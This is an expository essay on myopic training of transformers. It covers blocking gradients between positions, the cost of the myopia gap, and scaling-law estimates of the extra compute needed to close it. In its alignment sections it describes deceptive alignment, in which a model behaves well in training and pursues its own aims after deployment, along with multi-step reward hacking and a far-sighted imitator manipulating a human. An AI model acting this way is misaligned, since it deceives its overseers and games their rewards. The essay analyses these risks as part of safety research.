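# What myopic training and restricted attention cost transformers as they grow

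## What it means to stop a transformer preparing for later tokens

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Developers train it on a large body of existing text, adjusting it until those probabilities fit the tokens that actually followed. Although each prediction concerns a single token, training also shapes the network to do work at one position that helps only with predictions at later positions. Researchers can switch this effect off, but it is an open question how much worse the models then predict and whether the damage grows with their size.

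### How a later prediction shapes an earlier computation

If each word in the sentence *The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in the city of Paris* is one token, *Tower* is at position 3 and *of* is at position 10. (Real systems often split rarer words such as *Eiffel*.) The model has to predict *is* at position 3 and *Paris* at position 10.

The model processes every position through the same stack of layers, perhaps a dozen in a small model and about a hundred in a large one. At each layer, every position has a vector of numbers called its hidden state. A layer updates the hidden states in two steps, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe as a read and then a compute. The read step is attention. The layer derives a query, a key and a value, each a vector, from each position's hidden state. To update position 10, it compares that position's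 query with the keys of positions 1 to 10, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. The keys determine how strongly a later position reads an earlier one, and the values determine what it receives. A mask hides everything to the right, so position 10 gets no information from *Paris*. In the compute step, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. All these operations use parameters, which are numbers set by training. The same parameters are used at every position, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has.

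Cross-entropy loss scores the prediction at each position as −ln *p* nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives *Paris* a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 nats at position 10, and at 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11. Training adds up the losses over all positions and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the sum. This direction is given by the gradient, which software computes by working backwards from the loss through each operation that contributed to it.

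Now follow the loss at position 10 backwards. It runs into the hidden state at position 10 and from there into attention, where the path divides, because position 10 took part of its information from position 3. The gradient therefore reaches the key and value at position 3, then the hidden state from which they came, then the parameters that produced that hidden state. If the model would have predicted *Paris* better had the state at *Tower* contained the tower's location, training changes the parameters so that next time it is more likely to. The prediction of *is* need not gain anything from this. (The output of the last layer is exempt, since no later position reads it.)

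Wu and colleagues treat each position as if it had its own copy of the parameters. The gradient then splits into one term for every pair of positions, giving the effect of the parameters at the earlier position on the loss at the later one. With ten positions there are 55 terms, of which ten link a position to its own loss and 45 link an earlier position to a later loss. Those 45 are the training signal for pre-caching, which means computing something at one position because it will help at later positions, even though it does not help the current prediction.

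*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also uses the Eiffel Tower as an example, alongside ROME, an interpretability study which found that language models recall facts about a noun as soon as it appears. janus takes this as confirmation that models work ahead, because the location is useless for predicting the next word, *is*. That seems too quick. In other texts *Tower* is followed by *in Paris*, so training a model only to predict the next token would also give some incentive for looking up the location at once. Wu and colleagues call this rival explanation breadcrumbs, meaning features that the model computes for the current prediction and that also happen to be useful at later positions. Finding useful information at an early position does not by itself distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, so one would want to intervene in training.

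### Restrictions that are easy to confuse

The direct way to stop this preparation is to delete the 45 terms with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes numbers forward unchanged but treats them as constants in the backward pass. With a stop-gradient on everything position 10 takes from earlier positions, position 10 can still read the hidden state at *Tower*, but the loss on *Paris* no longer sends a gradient back through that state. This is myopic training, whereas ordinary training leaves those gradients in place. All positions share their parameters, so the loss at position 10 still changes the parameters used at position 3, but only on the basis of what those parameters do at position 10. The finished model has the same architecture, number of parameters and access to the past as an ordinary one, but its earlier hidden states were not trained to help later positions. Later positions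 can therefore use only breadcrumbs, meaning information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions and that happens to be useful later.

Restricted attention limits which earlier tokens each position can read. With a sliding window, each position reads only a fixed number of the most recent tokens, while other schemes select a subset of them. If the window reaches only four places back, position 10 can't read position 3 directly. But it can still read position 7, which read position 3 one layer lower, and the gradient from the loss on *Paris* flows back along the same path. Training therefore still rewards preparing for later tokens. It may even reward it more, since position 7 now has to carry information about the tower that is of little use for its own prediction. Developers mostly restrict attention to save computation on long texts, which is separate from any effect on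 safety.

The word "myopic" also has an older use in reinforcement learning, where a system takes actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The horizon is the number of later steps whose reward counts in favour of an action. LessWrong's reference page *Myopia* describes the extreme case, in which an agent considers only immediate rewards. A recent method of this type is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Filan (2025) discussed in an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses one step to set up a trick that collects undeserved reward at another. It optimises each action only against a human's judgement of whether that action is good. The human may consider long-term consequences, but the eventual outcome does not affect the training of the earlier action.

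MONA does not change attention. An action of a language model can be a whole written reply, and gradients still flow freely between positions within that reply, so MONA does not reduce the incentive to prepare for later tokens. Conversely, a developer could block every gradient between positions and still reward the model for results that arrive a hundred steps later. Measuring how much one of these restrictions hurts a model therefore does not show how much another would.

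### Why anyone would want a myopic model

The wish to stop a model preparing for later tokens comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. One worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires aims of its own, behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it, and acts on those aims afterwards. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it. Such an agent gains nothing by cooperating now in order to defect later, so one of the conditions for deceptive alignment would be missing. He thought safety would also require a task that is itself safe to optimise, and adversarial training against other failures.

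Hubinger also describes a stop-gradient, an analogy he credits to Scott Garrabrant, but he means a barrier inside a model's own search. The model searches over its representation of the world for good actions and does not optimise beyond that barrier. The stop-gradient in attention is part of the training software and limits what training can adjust, so a model could have either one without the other.

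People disagreed from the beginning about how much myopia would reduce a model's capabilities, though nobody in the comments on the 2019 post had measurements. TurnTrout suggested there that a model should instead penalise itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective, and expected "less of a capabilities hit" from this. evhub replied that the effect of myopia depends on the scheme. It would hurt a system meant to learn human values, but help one that imitates a human who can consult the system itself, because a far-sighted imitator might return blank answers now to make the human easier to predict later. Abram Demski doubted the safety benefit, arguing that a system with a horizon of one second would still consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if that served its goal in the next half-second.

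A year later, Hubinger (2020) went further in *AI safety via market making*, arguing that almost any approach would need some form of myopia. In his proposal, one model predicts what a human will end up believing, and another produces arguments to shift that prediction. If the arguing model looks ahead, it can get more reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces. Hubinger wanted it to ignore even the next step, which he called per-step myopia. He contrasted this with per-episode myopia, where an agent plans freely within one run of a task but ignores all other runs. He thought per-step myopia was easier to enforce because an overseer only has to detect whether a model is optimising over multiple steps, not how far ahead it is optimising.

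Xu and Hubinger (2021) discuss the difficulties more fully in *Open Problems with Myopia*. In their toy example, pressing a button gives 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it, since refraining sacrifices reward now for reward later, which is one way of viewing deception. But the agent might still refrain. If it expects its predecessors to reason as it does, it may treat its own restraint as evidence of theirs and conclude that refraining leaves it 9 points better off. Or suppose the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent unsure of the current step will refrain if it thinks the chance of being past that point is more than 10%. Xu and Hubinger want myopic cognition, a property of how the finished system reasons, and they say that myopic training is not enough to produce it. That caveat also applies to gradient blocking.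 *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (August 2021) addresses cognition directly, seeking a decision rule that forbids deception but leaves the AI otherwise competent.

### Which kinds of myopia language models have

Hubinger's early proposals concerned agents in general. With large language models the question became whether next-token training already makes a system myopic, and janus answers that this depends on the sense of the word. (The authorship is odd. The post stands under janus's account, but the acknowledgements thank janus as a reviewer, and a closing note states that GPT-4 wrote most of the text from a human's ideas.)

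Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. Next-token training does not encourage it, because thinking ahead can improve the very next prediction. To guess the next move in a recorded chess game, for example, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply. Prediction myopia, which janus also calls value myopia, means giving weight only to the accuracy of the next prediction. Ordinary training does not encourage that either, because the loss on *Paris* also trains the computation at the earlier token *Tower*.

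Consequence-blindness is different from not preparing for later tokens. A consequence-blind model chooses its output without regard to what the output will cause, and training on fixed text pushes models that way because the text exists before the model predicts anything. Whatever the model predicts at position 10, the next token is still *Paris* and the later losses don't change. Training therefore never favours a prediction for making the rest of the text easier to predict, although it does favour hidden states that do so.

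Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on the post, built a small model that shows both effects together. A shared component interprets an input *x*. One head predicts a first target from that interpretation, and another head predicts a second target from the interpretation plus the true value of the first. Suppose the first target is the *x*-th Fibonacci number, the second target is the next one, and only the first head is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers. For *x* = 10, the first head could help the second by outputting 55.0000000000034, which encodes the previous number, 34, in the decimals. Training does not encourage this, because the second head receives the true 55 whatever the first head outputs, and the loss on the second target never adjusts the first head. Both losses do adjust the shared component, and if that component is small, it will lose some accuracy on one target to gain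 accuracy on the other. The computation behind a hidden state at an early position corresponds to the shared component.

David Krueger asked whether a model would make such sacrifices even with infinite capacity. Oesterheld thought not, and attributed them entirely to capacity constraints. If he is right, a model's size affects how much predicting the current token and preparing for later ones compete for computation. But a larger model may also have more worth preparing, so blocking gradients would not necessarily reduce its performance less.

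Consequence-blindness weakens once a model's own outputs enter its training. janus makes this point about training text that language models wrote or influenced, and it applies more directly to reinforcement learning, where reward depends on what the model's outputs lead to. Blocking gradients in attention removes the training pressure against prediction myopia, but it does not restore consequence-blindness or stop a model from computing several chess moves ahead when that helps with the current token. This is much less than people hoped for in the early alignment posts.

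Whether developers would accept even this much depends on how much performance they would lose. evhub borrows Paul Christiano's test for any safety requirement, which is that it should not make a hard problem much harder. janus reports a first hint of how gradient blocking fares on that test, from informal experiments at the AI safety company Conjecture. The team trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and with training settings tuned separately for each architecture. The myopic models did almost as well at 117 million parameters, but the gap grew with size. janus warns against treating this as strong evidence, and it is indeed weak, since it covers only four sizes and comes without figures. But if the pattern is real, trials on small models would understate the loss in large ones, where people most want protection against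 deception. A researcher with a 117-million-parameter model would see little loss from myopic training, while a company whose models are thousands of times larger could lose too much to compete with firms that did without it.

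## How the cost of myopia is defined, and why it could rise or fall with size

In a myopic model, earlier positions do less to prepare for later ones, which hurts later predictions, but the model can use all its computation on the current prediction, which helps. A single difference in loss, like the one in the Conjecture runs, combines the two effects. Wu and colleagues define the cost of myopia in a way that lets us separate them, which matters here because they may change in different directions as a model grows.

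### The gradient as a table of positions

For texts of *n* tokens, we again pretend that each position *i* has its own copy θᵢ of the parameters. The average loss at position *j*, ℓⱼ, depends only on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ. The total loss ℓ is the sum of all the ℓⱼ.

Now let g(*i*, *j*) be the gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ. An online summary of the paper, *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), explains this as a small experiment: change the parameters slightly at position *i* only, leave them alone everywhere else, and see how the loss at position *j* responds. In a real transformer all the copies are equal, so the training gradient is the sum of the lot:

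∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ g(*i*, *j*), with *i* running from 1 to *n* and *j* from *i* to *n*.

These terms form a table with a row for each position whose parameters change and a column for each position whose loss counts. The entries above the diagonal are the signal for pre-caching.

In a long text, nearly all the entries lie above the diagonal, but they matter less than one would expect from their number. Wu and colleagues compared the combined diagonal part with the combined off-diagonal part at saved checkpoints from the training of Pythia-410M, an openly released model with 410 million parameters, and found that the diagonal part was consistently larger.

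*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same double sum and calls the diagonal part "prediction" and the rest "state". The gradients from both parts pass through the same hidden state, so the paper argues that the two jobs compete for it and that a model would predict better if each had a separate hidden state.

### What counts as a myopic model

If each position in the text has its own copy of the parameters, myopia is easy to define. The first copy, θ₁, minimises the first position's loss, ℓ₁. Then θ₂ minimises ℓ₂ with θ₁ held fixed, and so on to the end of the text, so no copy is chosen to reduce the loss at a later position.

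Shared parameters make this harder, because the θ used to compute position 10 also produces the hidden states at positions 1 to 9. Searching for the θ with the lowest loss at position 10 would therefore favour parameters that prepare well for that position, which a myopic model is not supposed to do. The solution is to treat the past and the present as separate inputs. Let *F*(φ, θ) be the total loss when the computation at each current position uses θ and all the positions before it used φ. Ordinary training minimises *F*(θ, θ), where past and present change together. A parameter setting *m* is myopic if it is the best choice for the present when the past is fixed at *m*, i.e. if *m* minimises *F*(*m*, θ) over all θ. As in a game-theoretic equilibrium, no change to the present computation alone would lower the loss.

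The myopia gap is then *F*(*m*, *m*) − *F*(*o*, *o*), where *o* is the best ordinary setting and *m* is the best of the myopic ones, if there are several. It can't be negative, because *m* is also an option in ordinary training. The gap depends on both the architecture and the dataset, so the same transformer might have almost no gap on one kind of data and a large one on another. Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis is the claim that the gap is small.

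The gap compares two models that may have little in common, and a small gap doesn't show how much preparation any particular ordinary model does. The local myopia bonus is meant to measure that. It is *F*(*o*, *o*) minus the lowest value of *F*(*o*, θ) over all θ, which is how much current predictions would improve if the present computation were optimized for them while the past stayed as the ordinary model computed it, with all its preparation. To estimate the bonus, Wu and colleagues freeze a trained ordinary model and train a second model of the same architecture that takes all its past hidden states from the frozen one, so it benefits from the preparation without having to do any.

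### Bonus and malus

A text with two positions illustrates the gap. In this example, the model can compute only one of two features at position 1. Feature A lowers the loss by 0.3 nats at position 1 and 0.1 at position 2. Feature B lowers it by 0.1 at position 1 and 0.5 at position 2. Ordinary training learns B because the total reduction is 0.6 nats for B and 0.4 for A, while myopic training learns A because it counts only the reduction at position 1.

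Compared with the ordinary model, the myopic one predicts better at position 1 by 0.2 nats and worse at position 2 by 0.4. The improvement is the myopia bonus, and the loss at the later position is the myopia malus. The gap is the malus minus the bonus, which comes to 0.2 nats. (Wu and colleagues write the bonus as a negative number, −0.2, and add the two.)

In a longer text, each position has its own bonus and malus. Wu and colleagues calculate these by making the ordinary model myopic one position at a time, from left to right. At step *i*, position *i* becomes myopic, the positions before it already are, and the positions after it adjust to minimize the total loss. The fall in the loss at *i* is that position's bonus, and the rise in the total of all later losses is its malus. The sum of malus minus bonus over all positions equals the gap. The bonus can't exceed the malus at any position,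 because then the far-sighted choice there would not have been optimal.

The same gap can therefore describe very different models. With a malus of 2.1 nats and a bonus of 2.0, the ordinary model gives up a lot of current accuracy to serve later positions, for a net gain of only 0.1. With a malus of 0.11 and a bonus of 0.01, it gives up almost none, and the net gain is again 0.1. The gap measures how much worse myopic training makes predictions overall, but the bonus is needed to tell how much an ordinary model sacrifices for later predictions. Computing the exact bonus requires a separate optimisation for each position, each equivalent to a full training run, so Wu and colleagues measure the local version instead.

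### Training without the off-diagonal terms

Myopic gradient descent drops every off-diagonal entry from the table and is otherwise the same as ordinary training. In terms of *F*, it uses the derivative with respect to the present parameters, ignores the derivative with respect to the past ones, and sets both to the new parameters after each step.

In practice, a stop-gradient in attention performs the deletion. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, Wu and colleagues apply it to the hidden state at *Tower* before the layer multiplies that state by the key and value weights. The loss on *Paris* therefore still trains those weights, because they count as part of the computation at position 10, which attends to *Tower*. Information can travel from position 3 to position 10 directly or through any combination of the six positions between them, which makes 64 routes even before counting layers. The stop-gradient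 applies wherever one position attends to another, so it blocks the gradient along every route.

Wu and colleagues point out that assigning the key and value weights to the reader is a choice. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a cut one step later, after the keys and values have been computed. Position 10 can still adapt its query and what it does with the result of attention, but the key and value weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. I would expect a model trained this way to make worse use of its breadcrumbs and so show a larger gap. Both versions are called myopic training, but I would be reluctant to compare their results directly.

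Wu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, this procedure arrives at a myopic model as defined above if *F* meets three conditions. It must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes only gradually; strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum; and forward-biased, meaning roughly that the loss depends more on the present parameters than on the past ones. Each step then brings any two parameter settings closer together by a fixed factor, so training converges to one point. At that point no change to the present parameters alone would lower the loss, so the model is myopic. If each position has its own copy of the parameters, forward bias is unnecessary, because position 1 settles first, then position 2, and so on.

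No standard transformer meets the strong convexity condition. Swapping two units in a feedforward layer, along with their weights, gives a different parameter setting with exactly the same loss, and a strongly convex function can't have two minima. Forward bias is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues call it plausible because the past affects the present only through attention, while the present computation uses both attention and the feedforward network. The larger diagonal gradients in Pythia-410M also suggest forward bias, but the condition concerns second derivatives, which those measurements don't cover.

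Without forward bias, myopic descent can diverge even when the cost of myopia is zero, as an example with a single parameter shows. Let *F*(φ, θ) = 2.5φ² − 2φθ + 0.5θ², where φ is the parameter's past value and θ its present value. This function is smooth and strongly convex. Ordinary training minimises *F*(θ, θ) = θ² and ends at 0. The only myopic setting is also 0, so the gap is zero. But the best present value is always twice the past value, so if myopic descent starts at 1, the parameter moves up towards 2. Once it reaches 1.1, the past value is also 1.1 and the best present value has risen to 2.2. The parameter therefore keeps growing, and the loss grows without limit. An experimenter would measure a very large cost of myopia, even though the cost as defined is zero.

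There is no evidence that language models go wrong this badly, but Rofin and colleagues found that a myopic model trained on Othello games learned much less stably than an ordinary one. A measured gap can therefore include a failure of training as well as the cost of myopia as defined. It can also be too small if the ordinary model falls short of its best.

A reviewer of the *Distillation* post raised a related worry that giving both models the same number of training steps might disadvantage the myopic one. A co-author of the paper replied that nobody knew how to quantify this, and that any such disadvantage would strengthen the finding that small models do little pre-caching. That is a good answer where the measured gap is small, but it doesn't resolve the worry about the finding that the gap grows with model size, because larger myopic models might fall further short of what they could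 reach.

### Where a feature's training signal comes from

The table of positions shows which loss adjusts which computation, but it doesn't explain why a particular feature appears in a particular hidden state. For this Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient differently. They pick one hidden state, at position *i* and layer *k*, and compute the gradient of each loss *L*ⱼ twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient on that hidden state alone. The total then falls into these parts:

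- direct = ∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ᵢ(stopped)
- pre-cached = the sum of ∇*L*ⱼ − ∇*L*ⱼ(stopped) over all later positions *j*
- shared = the sum of ∇*L*ⱼ(stopped) over all positions *j*

For the hidden state at *Tower*, the direct part comes from the prediction of *is*, and the pre-cached part comes from the predictions of all the words after *is*. The shared part reaches the parameters without passing through that hidden state, but it affects what the model computes at *Tower* because the same parameters operate at every position.

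Wu and colleagues do not analyse this sharing, and it makes a myopic model less deprived than one might think. Suppose that in many texts a landmark's name comes at position 30 and its city follows immediately. Looking up the city helps with the very next token there, so myopic training encourages it, and the parameters that learn to do it also operate at position 3, where the city isn't needed until later. With separate parameters for each position this help would disappear. (The shared part also contains other positions' preparation for still later ones, and that does go under myopic training.)

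But sharing can't supply a feature that has no immediate use anywhere. Rofin and colleagues argue that this prevents myopic training from directly reinforcing many circuits that need two layers of attention. Their example is the induction head, a mechanism that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains *Marie Curie* and later *Marie* again, the first attention layer records at *Curie* that the preceding token was *Marie*. At the second *Marie*, the next attention layer finds that record and copies the token at its position, *Curie*. If the record doesn't help predict the word after *Curie*, the only training signal for making it comes from the loss at later positions, and myopic training blocks that signal. Myopic models failed on a toy task built to require such a circuit.

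The word "deliberate" matters here because, in ordinary language, the preceding token often helps predict the next one. A myopic model therefore has a reason to record it anyway, and the second layer can learn to use that record as a breadcrumb. The argument holds strictly only for features that are useless for predicting the next token at every position. Theory can't establish how much of language modelling depends on such features.

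### What should happen as models grow

One prediction is that larger models sacrifice less current accuracy to prepare for later positions. Oesterheld attributed this sacrifice entirely to limited capacity in the exchange under janus's post. If that is right, a model with enough spare capacity can prepare for later positions without predicting the current token less accurately, and the bonus shrinks towards zero. Even a small model should have spare capacity at some positions, since janus expects models to spend most of their computation on the future when the current token is easy to predict.

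The other prediction is that preparation becomes more valuable. Larger models usually have more layers. Monea and colleagues' models, for example, range from 8 layers at 53 million parameters to 48 at 1.678 billion. A position can read what another has computed only in a later layer, so the small model can pass results on at most 7 times in succession and the large one 47 times. In a myopic model, every intermediate result in such a chain must also be useful at its own position, or be useful somewhere else and arrive by sharing. If nine in ten intermediate features met this condition independently, every feature in a chain of three would meet it 73% of the time, and every feature in a chain of ten 35% of the time. The independence is surely unrealistic, but the example shows why the malus might rise with depth even if most individual features are breadcrumbs.

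These predictions do not contradict each other, because the first is about the bonus and the second is about the malus. The gap is the malus minus the bonus, so if only the bonus shrinks, the gap grows. Spare capacity lowers the gap only if the malus falls too, which depends on whether the myopic model uses that capacity for things that later positions need.

An extension of the two-position example shows this. Feature A stays as before, feature B lowers the loss at position 1 by either 0.1 nats or nothing, and the model has room for either one feature or both. We assume that the two features' reductions in loss add up.

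| B's saving now | Room for | Ordinary training gives | Myopic training gives | Bonus | Malus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one | B | A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | both | A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | one | B | A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | both | A and B | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the extra room removes the bonus, as the first prediction requires. If B has some immediate use, the myopic model learns it as soon as there is room, and the gap closes. If B has no immediate use, the ordinary model adds A to the B it already had, while the myopic model gains nothing from adding B, so the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

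The definition also behaves oddly in the last row. B makes no difference at position 1, so a model with both features predicts as well there as a model with A alone, and both count as myopic. The definition takes the best myopic model, which has B, so the gap is formally zero. Myopic training would not find that model, because nothing in the myopic gradient points towards B. If B made the current prediction even a thousandth of a nat worse, the best myopic model would have to drop it, and the gap would jump to 0.499. Such near-ties are presumably common in very large models, so for them the difference between trained models seems a better guide than the formal gap to how much myopic training hurts performance in practice.

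The malus could also fall with size. A larger model computes richer features for its immediate predictions, which leaves more breadcrumbs for later positions to use. It can also make up for missing preparation by doing the work at the position that needs it. This is limited, because a position that reads a thousand earlier tokens might have to repeat a piece of work for each of them, whereas with preparation each earlier position does its share once.

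Monea and colleagues provide some evidence on the first prediction. They trained a transformer that predicts the next token in one stream of computation and prepares information for later positions in another. Its advantage over a standard transformer grew from 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.678 billion, whereas it should have shrunk if larger models had ample capacity for both jobs. But much of this advantage comes from the extra computation in the new design. Against a control with the same extra computation but no separation, the advantage was 0.021 nats at the smallest size and 0.020 at the largest. So the two jobs seem to compete about as much in the larger models as in the small ones. Each design was trained only once at each size, and the evidence about the bonus is indirect because separating the jobs is a different intervention from forbidding one of them.

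The overall gap grew with size in both janus's informal runs and Wu and colleagues' later experiments. This could be due to a rising malus, a falling bonus, or larger myopic models training less well. Measuring the local myopia bonus at several sizes would help distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues estimated it only for a model with 124 million parameters.

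## How scaling laws turn a loss gap into a cost

A developer who uses myopic training can make up for the worse predictions by training a bigger model on more text. The extra computation this takes is a more practical measure of the disadvantage than the loss gap in nats. Scaling laws give a rough estimate of that computation. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that give a model's loss from its size and the amount of text used to train it. According to these formulas, a gap that takes little extra computation to close for a small model can take an impractical amount for a large one.

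### The formula and its constants

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the average loss in nats. The other five symbols are constants, which researchers choose so that the formula fits their runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave each term a meaning. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters with which to approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. E is often called the floor or the irreducible loss, and the other two terms together make up the reducible loss.

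The formula grew out of earlier work at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors. They found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as there is enough text. Their laws let the loss fall toward zero, although they noted that it must level off before then. They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

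Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were too high, which made training on less text look worse than it is. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and took the same compute to train.

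The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 runs from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's figures, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. The two versions are:

- Hoffmann and colleagues, as published: L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28
- Besiroglu and colleagues: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

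Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting software, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and so stopped before finding the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The published confidence intervals had been a warning sign, because they were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 runs. Another was the published formula's optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the paper's other two methods. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

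*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original paper's practical guidance on balancing model size against the amount of training text holds up well. For estimating the cost of a restriction, however, it matters more that the correction raised the loss floor by 0.13 nats.

### The price of 0.12 nats

Suppose a restriction raises the loss by 0.12 nats at every model size, which is about the gap Wu and colleagues measured between myopic and ordinary training at 124 million parameters. Suppose also that every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Here D is 20N, so the total is about 120N², and a model twice as big needs four times the compute.

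The usual measure of the extra compute is the compute multiplier. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the compute one method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute another method needs. For a restriction, it is the compute a constrained model needs to match an ordinary model's loss, divided by the ordinary model's compute.

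With the published constants, an ordinary model of 124 million parameters has a loss of 3.37 nats. To match that loss despite its penalty, a constrained model must be large enough that an ordinary model of the same size would reach 3.25. Solving the formula for N gives 158 million parameters, which is 1.27 times the size and therefore 1.62 times the compute. The corrected constants give 157 million parameters and 1.59 times the compute, so the choice of constants makes almost no difference at this size.

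At 70 billion parameters, the choice between the published and corrected constants makes a great difference. With the published constants, the ordinary model has 0.247 nats of reducible loss. To match it, the constrained model has to get its own reducible loss down to 0.127, which takes about 650 billion parameters and 86 times the compute. With the corrected constants, the ordinary model has only 0.157 nats, and the constrained model has to get down to 0.037, which takes 4.1 trillion parameters, 82 trillion tokens and nearly 3,500 times the compute.

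| | Published constants | Published, without rounding | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (nats) | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Compute multiplier at 124 million parameters | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| Reducible loss at 70 billion (nats) | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Compute multiplier at 70 billion | 86 | 138 | about 3,470 |
| Size beyond which no compute is enough | about 780 billion | about 570 billion | about 150 billion |

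Everything in this table except the floors is calculated from the fitted formulas, and nobody has measured these multipliers. The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter has little effect on the results. If the constrained developer could choose the best ratio, the published constants would give a multiplier of about 64 at 70 billion parameters, and the corrected figure would hardly change.

A gap that stays constant in nats takes more and more compute to close as models grow, because the developer has to recover it from a shrinking reducible loss. With the corrected constants, reducible loss makes up 45% of the total loss at 124 million parameters but only 8% at 70 billion. Once the ordinary model has less than 0.12 nats of reducible loss left, no constrained model can match it, however big it is.

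How fast the compute multiplier grows depends mainly on the floor. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the two formulas give losses that differ by less than 0.04 nats but multipliers that differ by a factor of 40. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their floor at 0.03 nats, nearly as much as the 0.037 nats that the constrained model would have left above it. The 4.1 trillion parameters are also about 250 times the size of the largest models used in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute has no floor, and if we apply it at the same losses, making up for the penalty takes only about 2 times the compute for the small model and 3.5 times for the large one. This comparison is rough, since the loss also depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. I would therefore not treat 3,500 as an estimate, though it shows that a multiplier of this size can't be excluded.

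The choice of constants matters much less if we ask how small an ordinary model could be and still match a constrained one with 70 billion parameters. This is because the formula then only has to hold for smaller models, where there are data. With the corrected constants, the ordinary model would need 14 billion parameters and about a twenty-fourth of the compute. With the published constants, it would need 19 billion parameters and a fourteenth of the compute. These figures describe how much of its compute a constrained developer in effect wastes, whereas the multiplier in the table describes what it would take to catch up.

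### A shift, a lower exponent or a higher floor

A penalty of 0.12 nats at every size adds 0.12 to the irreducible loss E and leaves the other terms unchanged. A restriction could also multiply the reducible loss by a constant factor, or lower the exponents so that the loss falls more slowly with size.

A constant factor is the mildest of these. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, a power law is a straight line, and multiplying it by a constant gives a parallel line. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) found that training small models on far more text than is efficient, up to 640 tokens per parameter, shifted the line without noticeably changing its slope. A restriction with this effect would waste the same fraction of a developer's compute at every size.

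With a lower exponent, the lines diverge and the multiplier keeps rising. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent changed in the opposite, helpful direction when they copied a transformer's middle layers partway through training, which made the model deeper. An ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the result at a budget of 10^18 operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. They say this contradicts the conventional wisdom that architecture changes generally move only the constant. If that view is right for most changes, there is some reason to hope that restrictions also move only the constant, but it generalises from changes intended to improve a model.

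The table below compares the three possibilities for a restriction that raises loss by 0.12 nats at 124 million parameters, using the corrected constants and 20 tokens per parameter. The constant factor is 1.08. In the second row, the factor is also 1.08 at 124 million parameters, but both exponents are lower by 0.02. Each cell gives the loss gap between models of equal size, followed by the compute multiplier. These numbers are again calculated rather than measured.

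| Effect of the restriction | 124 million | Ten times the size | A thousand times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor | 0.12 nats, 1.5× | 0.053 nats, 1.5× | 0.010 nats, 1.5× |
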